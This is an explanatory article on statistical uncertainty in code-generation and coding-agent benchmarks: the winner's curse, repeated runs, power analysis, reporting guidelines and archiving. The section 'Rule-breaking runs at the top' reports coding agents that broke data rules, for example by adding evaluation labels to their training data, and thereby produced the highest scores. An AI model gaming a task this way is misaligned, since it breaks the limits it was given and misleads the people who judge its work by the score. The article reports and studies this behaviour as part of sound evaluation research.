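Choosing the top model inflates its score, just as choosing the best-scoring prompt does, and the effect grows with the number of models. If ten equally good models attempted 20 tasks, and any two of them disagreed on 35% of the tasks, as models A and B did, the highest score would average about 14 points above the models' true success rate. With 500 tasks, it would still be about 3 points too high.

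Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect, known as the winner's curse, on 14 public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks based on real software issues. They repeatedly drew 268 of these tasks at random, with replacement, and re-ranked all 173 entries. Each time, they measured how much the winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled down the average excess because the full benchmark has more tasks.

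Xu and colleagues estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high, and they could not reliably separate the top 13 entries. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks, at 3.1 points for a test of airline customer service and 3.9 points for a test of instruction following. In the instruction-following test, 19 of the 81 models shared the leading group.

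Xu and colleagues also checked the effect directly by choosing the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points. Their correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

### Reading a trend from three sizes

If three models are equally good and no scores tie, their scores will increase with model size one time in six by chance. A perfect ordering of three scores is therefore weak evidence that size helps.

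The shape of a trend is even less certain. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained 2.8 points per doubling of model size between 7B and 13B and 9.2 between 13B and 34B, which makes increasing size appear much more effective above 13B. On MBPP, the gains were nearly equal, at 6.3 and 5.8 points per doubling. The HumanEval gains would have been equal too if the 13B model had solved only about six more tasks.

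Newer studies also contain reversals that are hard to explain. In *Delulu* (2026), which asks models to fill in missing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B beat the 7B model on all four measures. The 7B model tended to keep writing where the 3B model stopped. The researchers used only one random seed and said they didn't have enough evidence to name a cause. All four measures scored the same answers, so their agreement doesn't rule out luck.

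A claim about size in general also needs several models of each size. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) divided small open models into three size groups. The average pass@1 of the largest and smallest groups differed by 13.6 points, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.087), although the largest group significantly outperformed the middle one. Testing on more tasks would make each model's score more precise, but it wouldn't show whether other models of the same size perform similarly.

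### Comparing different families

Models from different families also differ in their training data, tuning and preferred prompt format. Any of these can matter as much as size. The examples below are all HumanEval scores from Rozière and colleagues' paper:

- **Training data:** Code Llama 7B, which had extra training on code, scored 33.5%, while the general-purpose Llama 2 70B scored 30.5% with ten times as many parameters.
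- **Tuning:** A version of Code Llama 34B with different tuning, called Unnatural Code Llama, scored 62.2%, compared with 48.8% for the base model. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the 13B and 34B base models.
- **Prompt format:** StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters, appears with a score of 33.6% in its Python version and 40.8% with a special prompt. Code Llama 13B scored 36.0%, so which model looks better depends on which StarCoder result we use.

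Even models in the same family may be trained differently. Rozière and colleagues trained Code Llama 70B on twice as much data as the smaller versions. They also trained the 7B, 13B and 70B models, but not the 34B model, to fill in missing code. When they tested this fill-in training separately at 7B and 13B, it changed HumanEval pass@1 by less than one point, so it probably doesn't explain the 34B model's large lead over the 13B model. The 70B Instruct model also started from the Python version of Code Llama, while the smaller Instruct models started from the general version. Its 26-point lead over the 34B Instruct model therefore doesn't measure the effect of size alone.

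Coding style can affect how well a tool can check a model's programs. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, ESBMC initially couldn't read 69% of Qwen's programs and 23% of Gemma's, largely because it rejected a header file many programmers use as a shortcut. Qwen included this file in 59% of its programs and Gemma in none. After the researchers edited the code without changing the programs' behavior, ESBMC couldn't read 31% of Qwen's programs and 23% of Gemma's.

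*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026) concludes that a model's family matters more than its size. In its tests, the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.055 below the 7B version, and a newer 9B model could beat a 31B model from another family. But the surrounding software affected scores more than this difference in size. The 7B model scored 0.720 when it used the researchers' own system to find relevant code and 0.520 when it used Claude Code, a coding agent, instead.

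## Repeated runs of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the program that lets it run commands, edit files and act over many steps. To fix a bug, an agent might search a project for the relevant code, read a few files, change one, run the tests and try again after an error. Only the final state of the files counts toward its score.

Agents have the same sampling and rounding noise as models that answer once, but over far more text. Unlike single answers, their runs also vary because the output of every command becomes part of the text the model reads next. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, found several examples in the logs of agents building web applications. If an agent contacted a server that was still starting up, it got an error and took a different path. A command could finish within the 60-second limit in one run and exceed it in another. Lists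 of files could arrive in a different order, which changed the file the agent edited first.

An early difference between two runs can matter more for an agent than for a model writing one function, because the agent builds on its earlier work. If an agent edits the wrong file at step 3, it may spend steps 4 to 30 on that file. But an agent can also run tests and repair its mistakes, which may bring two runs back to the same result. Since the first effect increases variation and the second reduces it, researchers have to measure how much agents' scores vary.

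### Six runs of GPT-4

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 Turbo six times at temperature 0 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from public Python projects. The scores ranged from 17.33% to 18.67%, or 52 to 56 solved tasks.

Results on individual tasks varied much more. The six runs together solved 98 different tasks, although an average run solved only 54. The agent's pass@2 was 23.89%, about 6 points above its pass@1 of 17.94%, so a second run typically solved about 18 tasks that the first had failed. It also failed about 18 that the first had solved, so the total changed little.

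With 36 disagreements between two runs, the estimated standard deviation of a single run's score is 1.4 points, but the six totals had a standard deviation of 0.5. Six independent runs would be that close together about 2% of the time, so the narrow range was probably partly luck.

The larger figure is safer for judging the paper's comparisons between scaffold versions. Removing a worked example from the prompt lowered the score from 18.0% to 16.3%, but this drop could be noise, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Removing the special file-editing command lowered the score to 10.3%, which noise would not easily explain.

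### Ten runs on 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation on a much larger scale, with ten runs per setting on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training as a coding agent) and Mistral's Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. In each scaffold, they used both the temperature recommended by the model's developers and temperature 0. The 12 settings produced 60,000 trajectories (complete records of single attempts), averaging about 31 tool calls each.

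The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
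| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

In each setting, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A researcher who ran it once before and once after a change to the scaffold that had no effect could, by chance, report a 5-point improvement.

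Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation for any combination of model and scaffold, which fits the effects of batching on a model's arithmetic. Bjarnason and colleagues report that it sometimes increased the variation, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases could be due to chance. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 left the variation unchanged and lowered the average score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

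On 20 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviations in the table would correspond to 3.5 to 9 points. Zhou and colleagues' figures for models writing short LeetCode programs at a low temperature were 2.4 to 6.6 points. The agents were therefore at most somewhat noisier than those models, and their scores look steady mainly because the benchmark has 500 tasks.

Devstral-2's score varied far more between scaffolds than between runs, and was almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym. The model led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in nano-agent but by only 0.5 in R2E-Gym, so a single run of each model in R2E-Gym would put DeepSWE-preview ahead about 40% of the time.

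### The first different token

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the token where two runs of the same task first differed. In nano-agent, the median position for DeepSWE-preview was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th token at temperature 0.6 and the 32nd at temperature 0. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

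In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

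This example doesn't show that the change of wording decided the outcome, because both runs still had most of their work left and could have gone right or wrong later. A direct test would restart the model many times from each wording and compare the success rates. Bjarnason and colleagues also suggest that longer tasks may amplify the variation, which is plausible, but they leave the question to future work.

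### Five attempts and the number of runs

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 implies that five attempts would include both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks, or about 187 of the 500. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so its results would be mixed on 27.1% of tasks.

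The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but according to its results section, this figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass^5 and pass@5 is wider than that for both of the agents above.

Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many runs a comparison needs for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of σ and the true gap is δ, each agent needs about

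$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, a 2-point gap takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gap about 36. The 1-point gap would take only 8 runs at the lowest standard deviation they observed (0.7 points) but 51 at the highest (1.8).

These numbers account for prediction noise only. Thirty-six runs could show that one agent is a point better on these 500 tasks, but the lead might not carry over to new ones. In a study with 20 tasks of the same kind, σ would be about 7.5 points, and detecting a 10-point gap on those tasks would take about 9 runs per agent.

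### Fifty-two runs of one job

A team choosing an agent may care about one recurring job whose results are better or worse rather than right or wrong. *Identical Runs, Different Results* examined such a job. The agent received a working program that trains a model to predict which US flights will leave late, and could change the code to improve the predictions. The researchers scored the finished program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen late flight gets a higher predicted risk of delay than a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting code scored 0.7148.

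The researchers paired three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between repeated runs of the same pairing was larger, at 0.0107. If someone compared two scaffolds on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker one would score higher 28% to 44% of the time.

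Next, the researchers replaced one of the models, GLM-5.3 Flash, with the larger GLM-5.3. The average score rose by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, so the larger model was almost certainly better at this job. If each model had been run only once, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time. The improvement was larger with the pi scaffold (0.0152) than with the OpenCode scaffold (0.0055).

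| Comparison | Difference in AUC | Difference in run-to-run standard deviations | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 21 |
| Best and worst scaffold with GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Best and worst scaffold with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 0.4 | 113 |

After seeing the results, the researchers picked the scaffold comparisons with the widest gaps. A team that chose two scaffolds in advance might well need more runs.

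### Keeping the best of three

Three attempts were too few to rank the pairings but enough to get a better program. The researchers calculated the gain from making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the program with the best score on a separate evaluation set. The median score on the unseen flights would rise by 0.0081, nearly as much as from switching to the larger model. With ten attempts, it would rise by 0.0136.

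Run-to-run variation makes a ranking unreliable, but it also lets the team gain by picking the best of several runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.0107, that is a gain of 0.0091, close to the calculated gain. The difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.0087, almost as large as the whole spread between the six pairings.

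Extra attempts mainly protect against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of the result by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

The team also needs a way to recognize the best attempt. That was easy here because the runs of a pairing ranked almost exactly the same on the evaluation set as on the unseen flights. A developer with five candidate bug fixes and incomplete tests may not know which fix works, so an agent's pass@5 can overstate what they will get from five attempts.

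Part of the gain was also specific to the year of the data. The evaluation set and the unseen flights both came from 2006. On flights from 2007, keeping the best of three attempts improved the median by only 0.0022. The study covers only one job, so other jobs could give larger or smaller gains.

### Rule-breaking runs at the top

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and the seven highest scores all came from those ten. In five of them, the agent added the labeled evaluation data to the training data. In the other five, its program calculated statistics from the whole batch of flights it had to score, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. Without the ten runs, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

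None of the agents had seen the flights used for the final score. The extra training data came from the same year as those flights, so it may really have improved the predictions, but using it was against the rules.

Anyone who keeps the highest-scoring attempt without checking it is therefore especially likely to pick one that broke the rules. If the seven top-scoring runs had been spread evenly over the pairings, a set of ten attempts would have included at least one about 20% of the time.

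Excluding the ten rule-breaking runs had little effect on the spread between pairings, but it reversed one close ranking. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Hermes averaged 0.7427 over all its runs and OpenCode 0.7417. Without the rule-breaking runs, Hermes fell to 0.7379 and OpenCode to 0.7400.

### Tasks that flip between runs

In the *WatchPoint* experiments, Yang and colleagues compared two runs of MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0. On the first attempt, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other, close to the 12% implied by the GPT-4 runs on SWE-bench Lite. The share solved on the first attempt changed much less, from 18.0% to 16.4%.

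These tasks came from web projects with 20 steps each, and an agent that failed a step twice had to skip the rest of the project, so one early failure could make it miss many later tasks. In one of the two runs, the agent received extra feedback before its second attempts. That feedback could have affected which later steps the agent reached, so noise alone may account for fewer than 113 flips, although Yang and colleagues treat every difference in first attempts as noise.

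Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran a GLM-5.1 agent five times on 16 Java scenarios, each with two simulated users. Of the 32 combinations, 15 passed the automatic checks every time, one failed every time and 16 had mixed results. Those 16 are half of the benchmark, although the paper describes the variation as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points".

The agent's overall quality score, which averages the pass rate with five ratings from a model judge, varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The pass rate alone varied much more, and the results on single tasks imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for one run. In the paper's main comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 81.2% of the checks and GPT-5.5 passed 75.0% in the same scaffold. If these models vary as much as GLM-5.1, that two-task difference is weak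 evidence of which is better.

### Gaps larger than the noise

Some differences between agents are large enough that three runs are sufficient to show them. In *GPUPhysBench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) had agents write fast GPU programs for 50 physics simulations. They ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI three times each, and counted the tasks on which an agent wrote a correct program that ran at more than half the speed of an expert's. Opus 5 did so on 64% to 66% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 38% to 42%. The worst run of Opus 5 was therefore 22 percentage points ahead of the best run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

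The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain this gap either. Opus 5 wrote the faster program on 38 of the 50 tasks. Some tasks were close variants of each other, but when Sun and colleagues counted each group of variants once, Opus 5 still led 65% to 35%.

Correctness would not have distinguished the two agents, because every run produced acceptable programs for at least 47 of the 50 tasks. A stricter speed threshold was also less informative, because in the first run Opus 5 exceeded 90% of the expert's speed on 11 tasks (22%) and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 8 (16%).

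The same benchmark can separate some models clearly and leave the order of others uncertain. In *EvoWeb*, the grades of Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 differed by 0.001, far less than either model's grade varied between runs. The gaps between the benchmark's performance tiers were 0.05 or more, about two standard deviations even for the noisiest models.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on speeding up 32 scientific programs and scored them by the average share of running time saved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, GPT-6 Astra 47.2% and Tencent's Hy4-Preview 45.2%. Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra's score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and Hy4-Preview's had one of 4.4 points. Timing the same finished programs again moved a score by about 1.5 points. Noise of this size could easily explain the 2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview, but not Claude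 Sonnet 5.5's 20-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

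## What a small study should run and report

A study with 20 or 40 tasks can support some conclusions well, but others, such as a ranking of two models, need more than one run of each model. It therefore makes sense to decide what to claim before deciding how many answers to collect.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The easiest claim to support is that a model can produce a given fault, because one program with a verified fault is enough. To show that a model can write code open to SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, a paper needs to include the prompt, the program and an input that exploits it. It should also give the number of attempts, since a fault that appeared once in 400 programs is a different finding from one that appeared in the first program generated. It is much harder to show that a model does not produce a fault. If ten runs of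 a task produce no fault, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, because a fault that common would not appear in any of the ten runs about 5% of the time.

A study that reports a failure rate should repeat its runs and define both the population of tasks and what counts as failure. "The model writes insecure code 30% of the time" is incomplete without the kind of code, such as Python functions that build a database query from user input. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved only 44% according to an independent check, so its failure rate was zero if failure means submitting nothing and 56% if it means not solving the task. Jarmak accepts a passing score as evidence of a capability only if the tasks match the intended work, the model hasn't already seen the solutions,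 and the tests reject wrong programs.

To rank models, a study needs to run each of them on the same tasks, and to use enough tasks to detect a gap that would matter. With a few dozen tasks, it can detect only very large gaps.

A claim about why one model wins needs a controlled change. If model A beats model B and is also newer, larger and from another company, researchers can't tell from the scores which difference was responsible. They can change the prompt, temperature or scaffold while holding everything else constant, but they can't change how a provider trained a hosted model. If they can only send prompts, they can test whether asking for an outline first raises A's score, but not whether A wins because its training data contained more Python. The outline test is another paired comparison and needs adequate statistical power, just as a ranking does.

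### A procedure in six steps

1. **Define the claim.** Write one sentence that names the models, the population of tasks, the measure and the smallest difference worth reporting.
2. **Run a pilot.** Two runs of each model on about 20 tasks give a first estimate of both kinds of noise. They also expose mistakes in the prompts, the tests and the script that extracts the code.
3. **Choose the number of tasks and runs.** If the budget is too small to detect the difference in step 1, change the claim now.
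4. **Fix the prompts, settings and scoring rules**, and store a dated copy. If the pilot led to changes in any of them, leave the pilot tasks out of the main study.
5. **Run all models in the same period**, alternating between them. A busy hour on the network or a change in the test environment will then affect them about equally.
6. **Analyze by task.** Average each model's runs on a task, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the uncertainty from these differences. The McNemar test fits only single runs, because averages over several runs are fractions.

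Suppose that in the pilot, model A solves 14 of 20 tasks in the first run and 13 in the second, and the result changes on five tasks. The share of tasks that changed is 0.25, and half of that, 0.125, estimates the prediction variance. The average score is 67.5%, so a single answer has a total variance of 0.675 × 0.325, or 0.219. Subtracting the prediction variance leaves about 0.094 for differences between tasks.

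A twenty-task pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many tasks the main study needs. Models A and B disagreed on seven of the twenty tasks, or 35%, but the 95% interval for that share runs from 18% to 57%. Across that interval, the team might need anywhere from 135 to 435 tasks to detect a 10-point gap. It could plan for the upper half of that range. It could also recalculate the share of disagreements partway through the study, as long as nobody looks at which model is ahead.

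### How to spend 200 generations

Suppose the budget allows 200 generated programs per model. The team could run 200 tasks once, 40 tasks five times or 20 tasks ten times. Take the model from Miller's temperature example, whose chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1 (data variance 1/12, prediction variance 1/6). For 40 tasks with five runs each, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{40}\left(\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1/6}{5}\right)=0.0029$$

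and its square root is 5.4 percentage points. The table does the same for the other designs and adds a fourth, with 100 tasks run twice. The last two columns are for a paired comparison of two such models, with 200 generations each and a correlation of 0.5 between their chances of solving a task. All the calculations assume independent answers, and those for new tasks also assume that the team draws its tasks at random.

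| Design | Standard error, same tasks | Standard error, new tasks | Standard error of the difference, new tasks | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, once | 2.9 points | 3.5 points | 4.6 points | 13 points |
| 100 tasks, twice | 2.9 points | 4.1 points | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 40 tasks, five times | 2.9 points | 5.4 points | 6.1 points | 17 points |
| 20 tasks, ten times | 2.9 points | 7.1 points | 7.6 points | 21 points |

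The four designs are equally precise for a claim about only the chosen tasks, but running more tasks gives a more precise estimate for similar tasks in general. This depends little on how much the tasks are assumed to differ in difficulty. If the average score is 50%, running 200 tasks once each gives a standard error of 3.5 points however much their difficulty varies. Running 20 tasks ten times each also gives 3.5 points if they are all equally hard, but 11.2 points if the model always solves half of them and never solves the rest.

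With an existing benchmark, running 100 tasks twice is probably the best choice. The result is about half a point less precise than with 200 tasks run once, but the second run shows how much the answers vary. Running 20 tasks ten times each makes sense when the question is about consistency, such as how often an agent completes each of 20 recurring jobs ten times in a row.

The calculation changes if people have to write the tasks. At half an hour each, 200 tasks take 100 hours and 20 tasks take ten, so the time needed to write tasks limits the study more than the number of generations does. With these variances, the cost formula from Zhou and colleagues makes ten runs the best choice when a task costs 50 times as much as an answer. But extra runs can't bring the standard error for 20 tasks below 6.5 points, so a team that can't write more tasks should make a narrower claim.

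### Guidelines for software-engineering studies

Few papers report what a reader needs to judge this kind of uncertainty. Arawjo cites a finding that 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, by Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), cites a survey of 572 code benchmarks in which 64% reported a single pass without controlling for randomness.

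The guidelines are the work of 22 researchers, who revised them several times up to June 2026 and also maintain them online. They separate requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). These are the main points for a study that compares models on programming tasks:

| | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date of the study | Reasons for choosing it; checksum or fingerprint, if available |
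| Settings | Every setting the researchers changed that affects the output | Default values too |
| Prompts | All prompts, with examples in the paper itself | How the researchers developed them |
| Tasks and measures | Reasons for choosing them, and their validity | How the researchers sampled the tasks; an analysis of failures |
| Repeated runs | | Several runs, a measure of spread and a reason for the number |
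| Comparison of models | | Suitable statistical tests, with effect sizes |
| Outputs | | Full prompts and responses |
| Open-weight model | | One as a baseline that others can rerun |
| Limits | The effect of nondeterminism, possible leakage of tasks into training data, and how far the results generalize | Steps taken to reduce these problems |

For an open-weight model, researchers can identify the exact version by reporting a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A second team can then use it to confirm that it has downloaded the same weights. For a hosted model, researchers can report only the version information the provider makes available.

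The guidelines require authors to discuss how nondeterminism affects their results but only recommend that they repeat the experiment. An author with one run can mention the problem but has no data on how much the results vary. The guidelines also say that reviewers should request minor revisions when details about a model's version or settings are missing. This works because authors can usually look those details up, but they can't add a second run after the provider has shut the model down.

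Baltes and colleagues suggest choosing the number of runs with a power analysis or by adding runs until the average and spread stabilize. The second method can mislead in a small study, because a stable average over 20 tasks may still be several points away from the score on other similar tasks.

The guidelines' list of suitable statistical tests also needs care. It includes the McNemar test, the Mann–Whitney U test and bootstrap comparisons. The Mann–Whitney test treats the two sets of scores as independent, so it loses the benefit of running both models on the same tasks. Applied to five total scores from each model, it tests only whether the models differ on those tasks. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small studies in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

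### How other guidance treats repeated runs

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) objects to the guide's treatment of repeated runs.

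A network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published its own advice in July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also has a reproducibility checklist for papers, which Baltes and colleagues describe as a list of things to disclose, including the experimental setup and statistics.

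| Guidance | Written for | Position on repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baltes and colleagues | Software-engineering researchers | Recommended, with a reason for the number |
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Technical staff who evaluate AI | One setting among others, mainly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty |
| Princeton University | NIST, as a comment on the draft | A basic requirement; the researchers use five runs per task |
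| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Third-party evaluators | Balance the number of tasks and trials against the budget |
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors of machine-learning papers | Disclosure of the setup and statistics |

Much of the disagreement between the NIST draft and the Princeton researchers comes from their different aims. The draft is mainly about measuring capability, and repeating runs is one of several ways to make an average score more precise. The Princeton researchers want to know whether an agent does the same thing each time, which a single run can't show. In their more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability also includes robustness to changed conditions and how well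 agents predict their own failures, so the result isn't only about variation between runs.

Two runs per task is a sensible minimum for a small code-generation study. It provides an estimate of prediction noise and leaves most of the budget for tasks. Five or more runs are worthwhile when the claim is about consistency. A disclosure checklist can make it obvious that a study used only one run, but the study still lacks the second run needed to estimate that noise.

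The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should score all models by the same rules, but may need different prompts for different models to measure the best that each can do. It recommends that they record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it offers little help with deciding whether a gap is real.

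In a separate NIST report, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state their statistical assumptions, including whether a score describes only a fixed set of questions or also applies to similar ones.

### The twenty-task study, reported twice

A typical paper would report the study of models A and B in one line:

> Model A outperforms model B at code generation (70% against 55% pass@1).

A full report of the same 40 answers could read as follows. The model names, dates and settings are invented.

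> On October 12, 2026, we sent 20 Python tasks once each to model-a-2026-08-01 and model-b-2026-06-15, alternating between the two. We wrote the tasks ourselves, and we fixed the prompts, tests and extraction script on October 5, before sending any task to either model. Both models received the same prompts, with temperature and top-p at 1, a limit of 4,000 output tokens and no system prompt. Model A solved 14 tasks (70%, 95% interval 48% to 85%) and model B solved 11 (55%, 34% to 74%). Of the 20 tasks, both models solved nine, only A solved five, only B solved two, and neither solved four. A's lead was 15 points, with a 95% interval from 12 points in B's favor to 40 points in A's, and an exact McNemar test gave p = 0.45. We used Wilson intervals for the scores and a Bonett–Price interval for the lead, all of which treat our tasks as a random sample, which they are not. These results do not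 show that either model writes better Python or that the two are equally good. We ran each task once, so we cannot say how much either score would change in another run, and we tried only one wording per task. The archive contains all 40 requests and raw responses, the extracted programs, the result of every test, and a copy of the software environment.

The full version takes about a third of a page and supports a weaker conclusion, but other teams can combine its results with their own. Suppose a second team gives the same snapshots 20 new tasks of the same kind, and A alone solves nine while B alone solves two. That result isn't significant by itself either (p = 0.07). Together, the two studies have 14 disagreements in A's favor and four in B's, which gives p = 0.03. This works only if teams publish their counts whatever the result, because combining only the studies in which A did well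 would make A look better than it is.

A study with more models or benchmarks can put the same information in a table. Miller recommends giving the number of questions and the standard error beside each score, plus the number of groups if some questions are related. A second table gives the difference between each pair of models, its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' results. A reader can use the correlation, which is 0.29 in the twenty-task study, to calculate the paired standard error from the models' separate standard errors without the results for each task.

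### When repeated runs cost too much

Cost is a weak objection to repeating runs on short programming tasks. A second run of the twenty-task study needs 40 more requests and no new tasks, prompts or tests. The objection is stronger for coding agents, which may take many steps on a single task. Repeated runs also use energy, and Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to weigh that against the gain in reliability.

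Researchers can save money by repeating only part of a study. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to make agents cheaper. They ran the unmodified agents three times in each of eight settings (four agent configurations on two benchmarks), but ran many of the modified versions only once. For those, they used the noise estimate from the matching unmodified agent and required a larger difference before calling an effect robust. With one baseline and three modifications, this takes six runs instead of the twelve needed for three runs of each.

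It assumes that a modification doesn't make an agent's results more variable. Hu and colleagues checked this in nine cases where they had also run the modified version repeatedly. They found no clear increase in noise in eight, and used the larger noise estimate for the other.

The check is reassuring but not very sensitive, because with only three total scores the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate, if the scores follow a normal distribution. Results on individual tasks would give a steadier estimate. The assumption is easier to defend for two versions of one agent than for two different models, where one may have many more borderline tasks than the other.

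If a team can run its evaluation only once, it can still publish the results for each task and limit its claim to what one run supports. It could also rerun a random 20 of its tasks. That won't make the main score much more precise, but it will show readers how many of the 20 gave a different result the second time.

### When the model is gone

Careful documentation is useful even for a hosted model that the provider may retire before anyone tries to replicate the study. A score for a dated snapshot still describes that snapshot, and the original study's repeated runs become more valuable after retirement because nobody can add more. Another team can also test the broader claim on newer models if the paper describes the tasks and prompts.

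An open-weight baseline lets a second team check everything in a study except the score of a retired model. If the team reruns the study's scripts on the same open weights and gets the original score within the noise, the tasks, prompts, tests and software environment are probably intact. If a hosted model's score has still moved by 28 points, the likely cause is the model or its hosting. If the open model's score has moved just as far, the scripts or environment are the more likely cause. Angermeir and colleagues had no such baseline when the code-translation study failed to reproduce, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

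The raw responses are the part of a hosted-model study that others can still check later. Without access to the model, another researcher can use them to apply a different extraction rule, add stricter tests, correct a wrong reference solution or recalculate the intervals. Chen, Zaharia and Zou used raw responses to find that formatting caused GPT-4's apparent decline in June 2023.

A useful archive for a code-generation study contains:

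- the exact text of each request, with the settings, date and time
- the full response before extraction, with the model name the provider returned
- the extracted program and its result on each test
- the tests, the scoring script and the versions of the language and libraries

Archiving responses takes little space for short programs, since 200 responses of 5,000 characters each come to about one megabyte. An agent's archive is larger because it should also include each command or tool call, its result and their order. Sharing it is still practical. Baltes and colleagues, for example, point to a public collection of 120 runs by three software-engineering agents, with 2,822 model interactions.

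The guidelines recommend publishing full outputs but do not require it, partly because responses can contain private or confidential material. A study that uses its own test tasks rarely has that problem, so it would be reasonable to require the archive for hosted models. If the tasks are published too, later models may be trained on them and score higher without being better at programming. The guidelines suggest keeping some tasks private and adding a unique marker to the published ones, so that researchers can later check whether a model reproduces the marker.

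Researchers have to test any other prompts and do any repeat runs while the model is still available, because they can't work out those results from saved answers.
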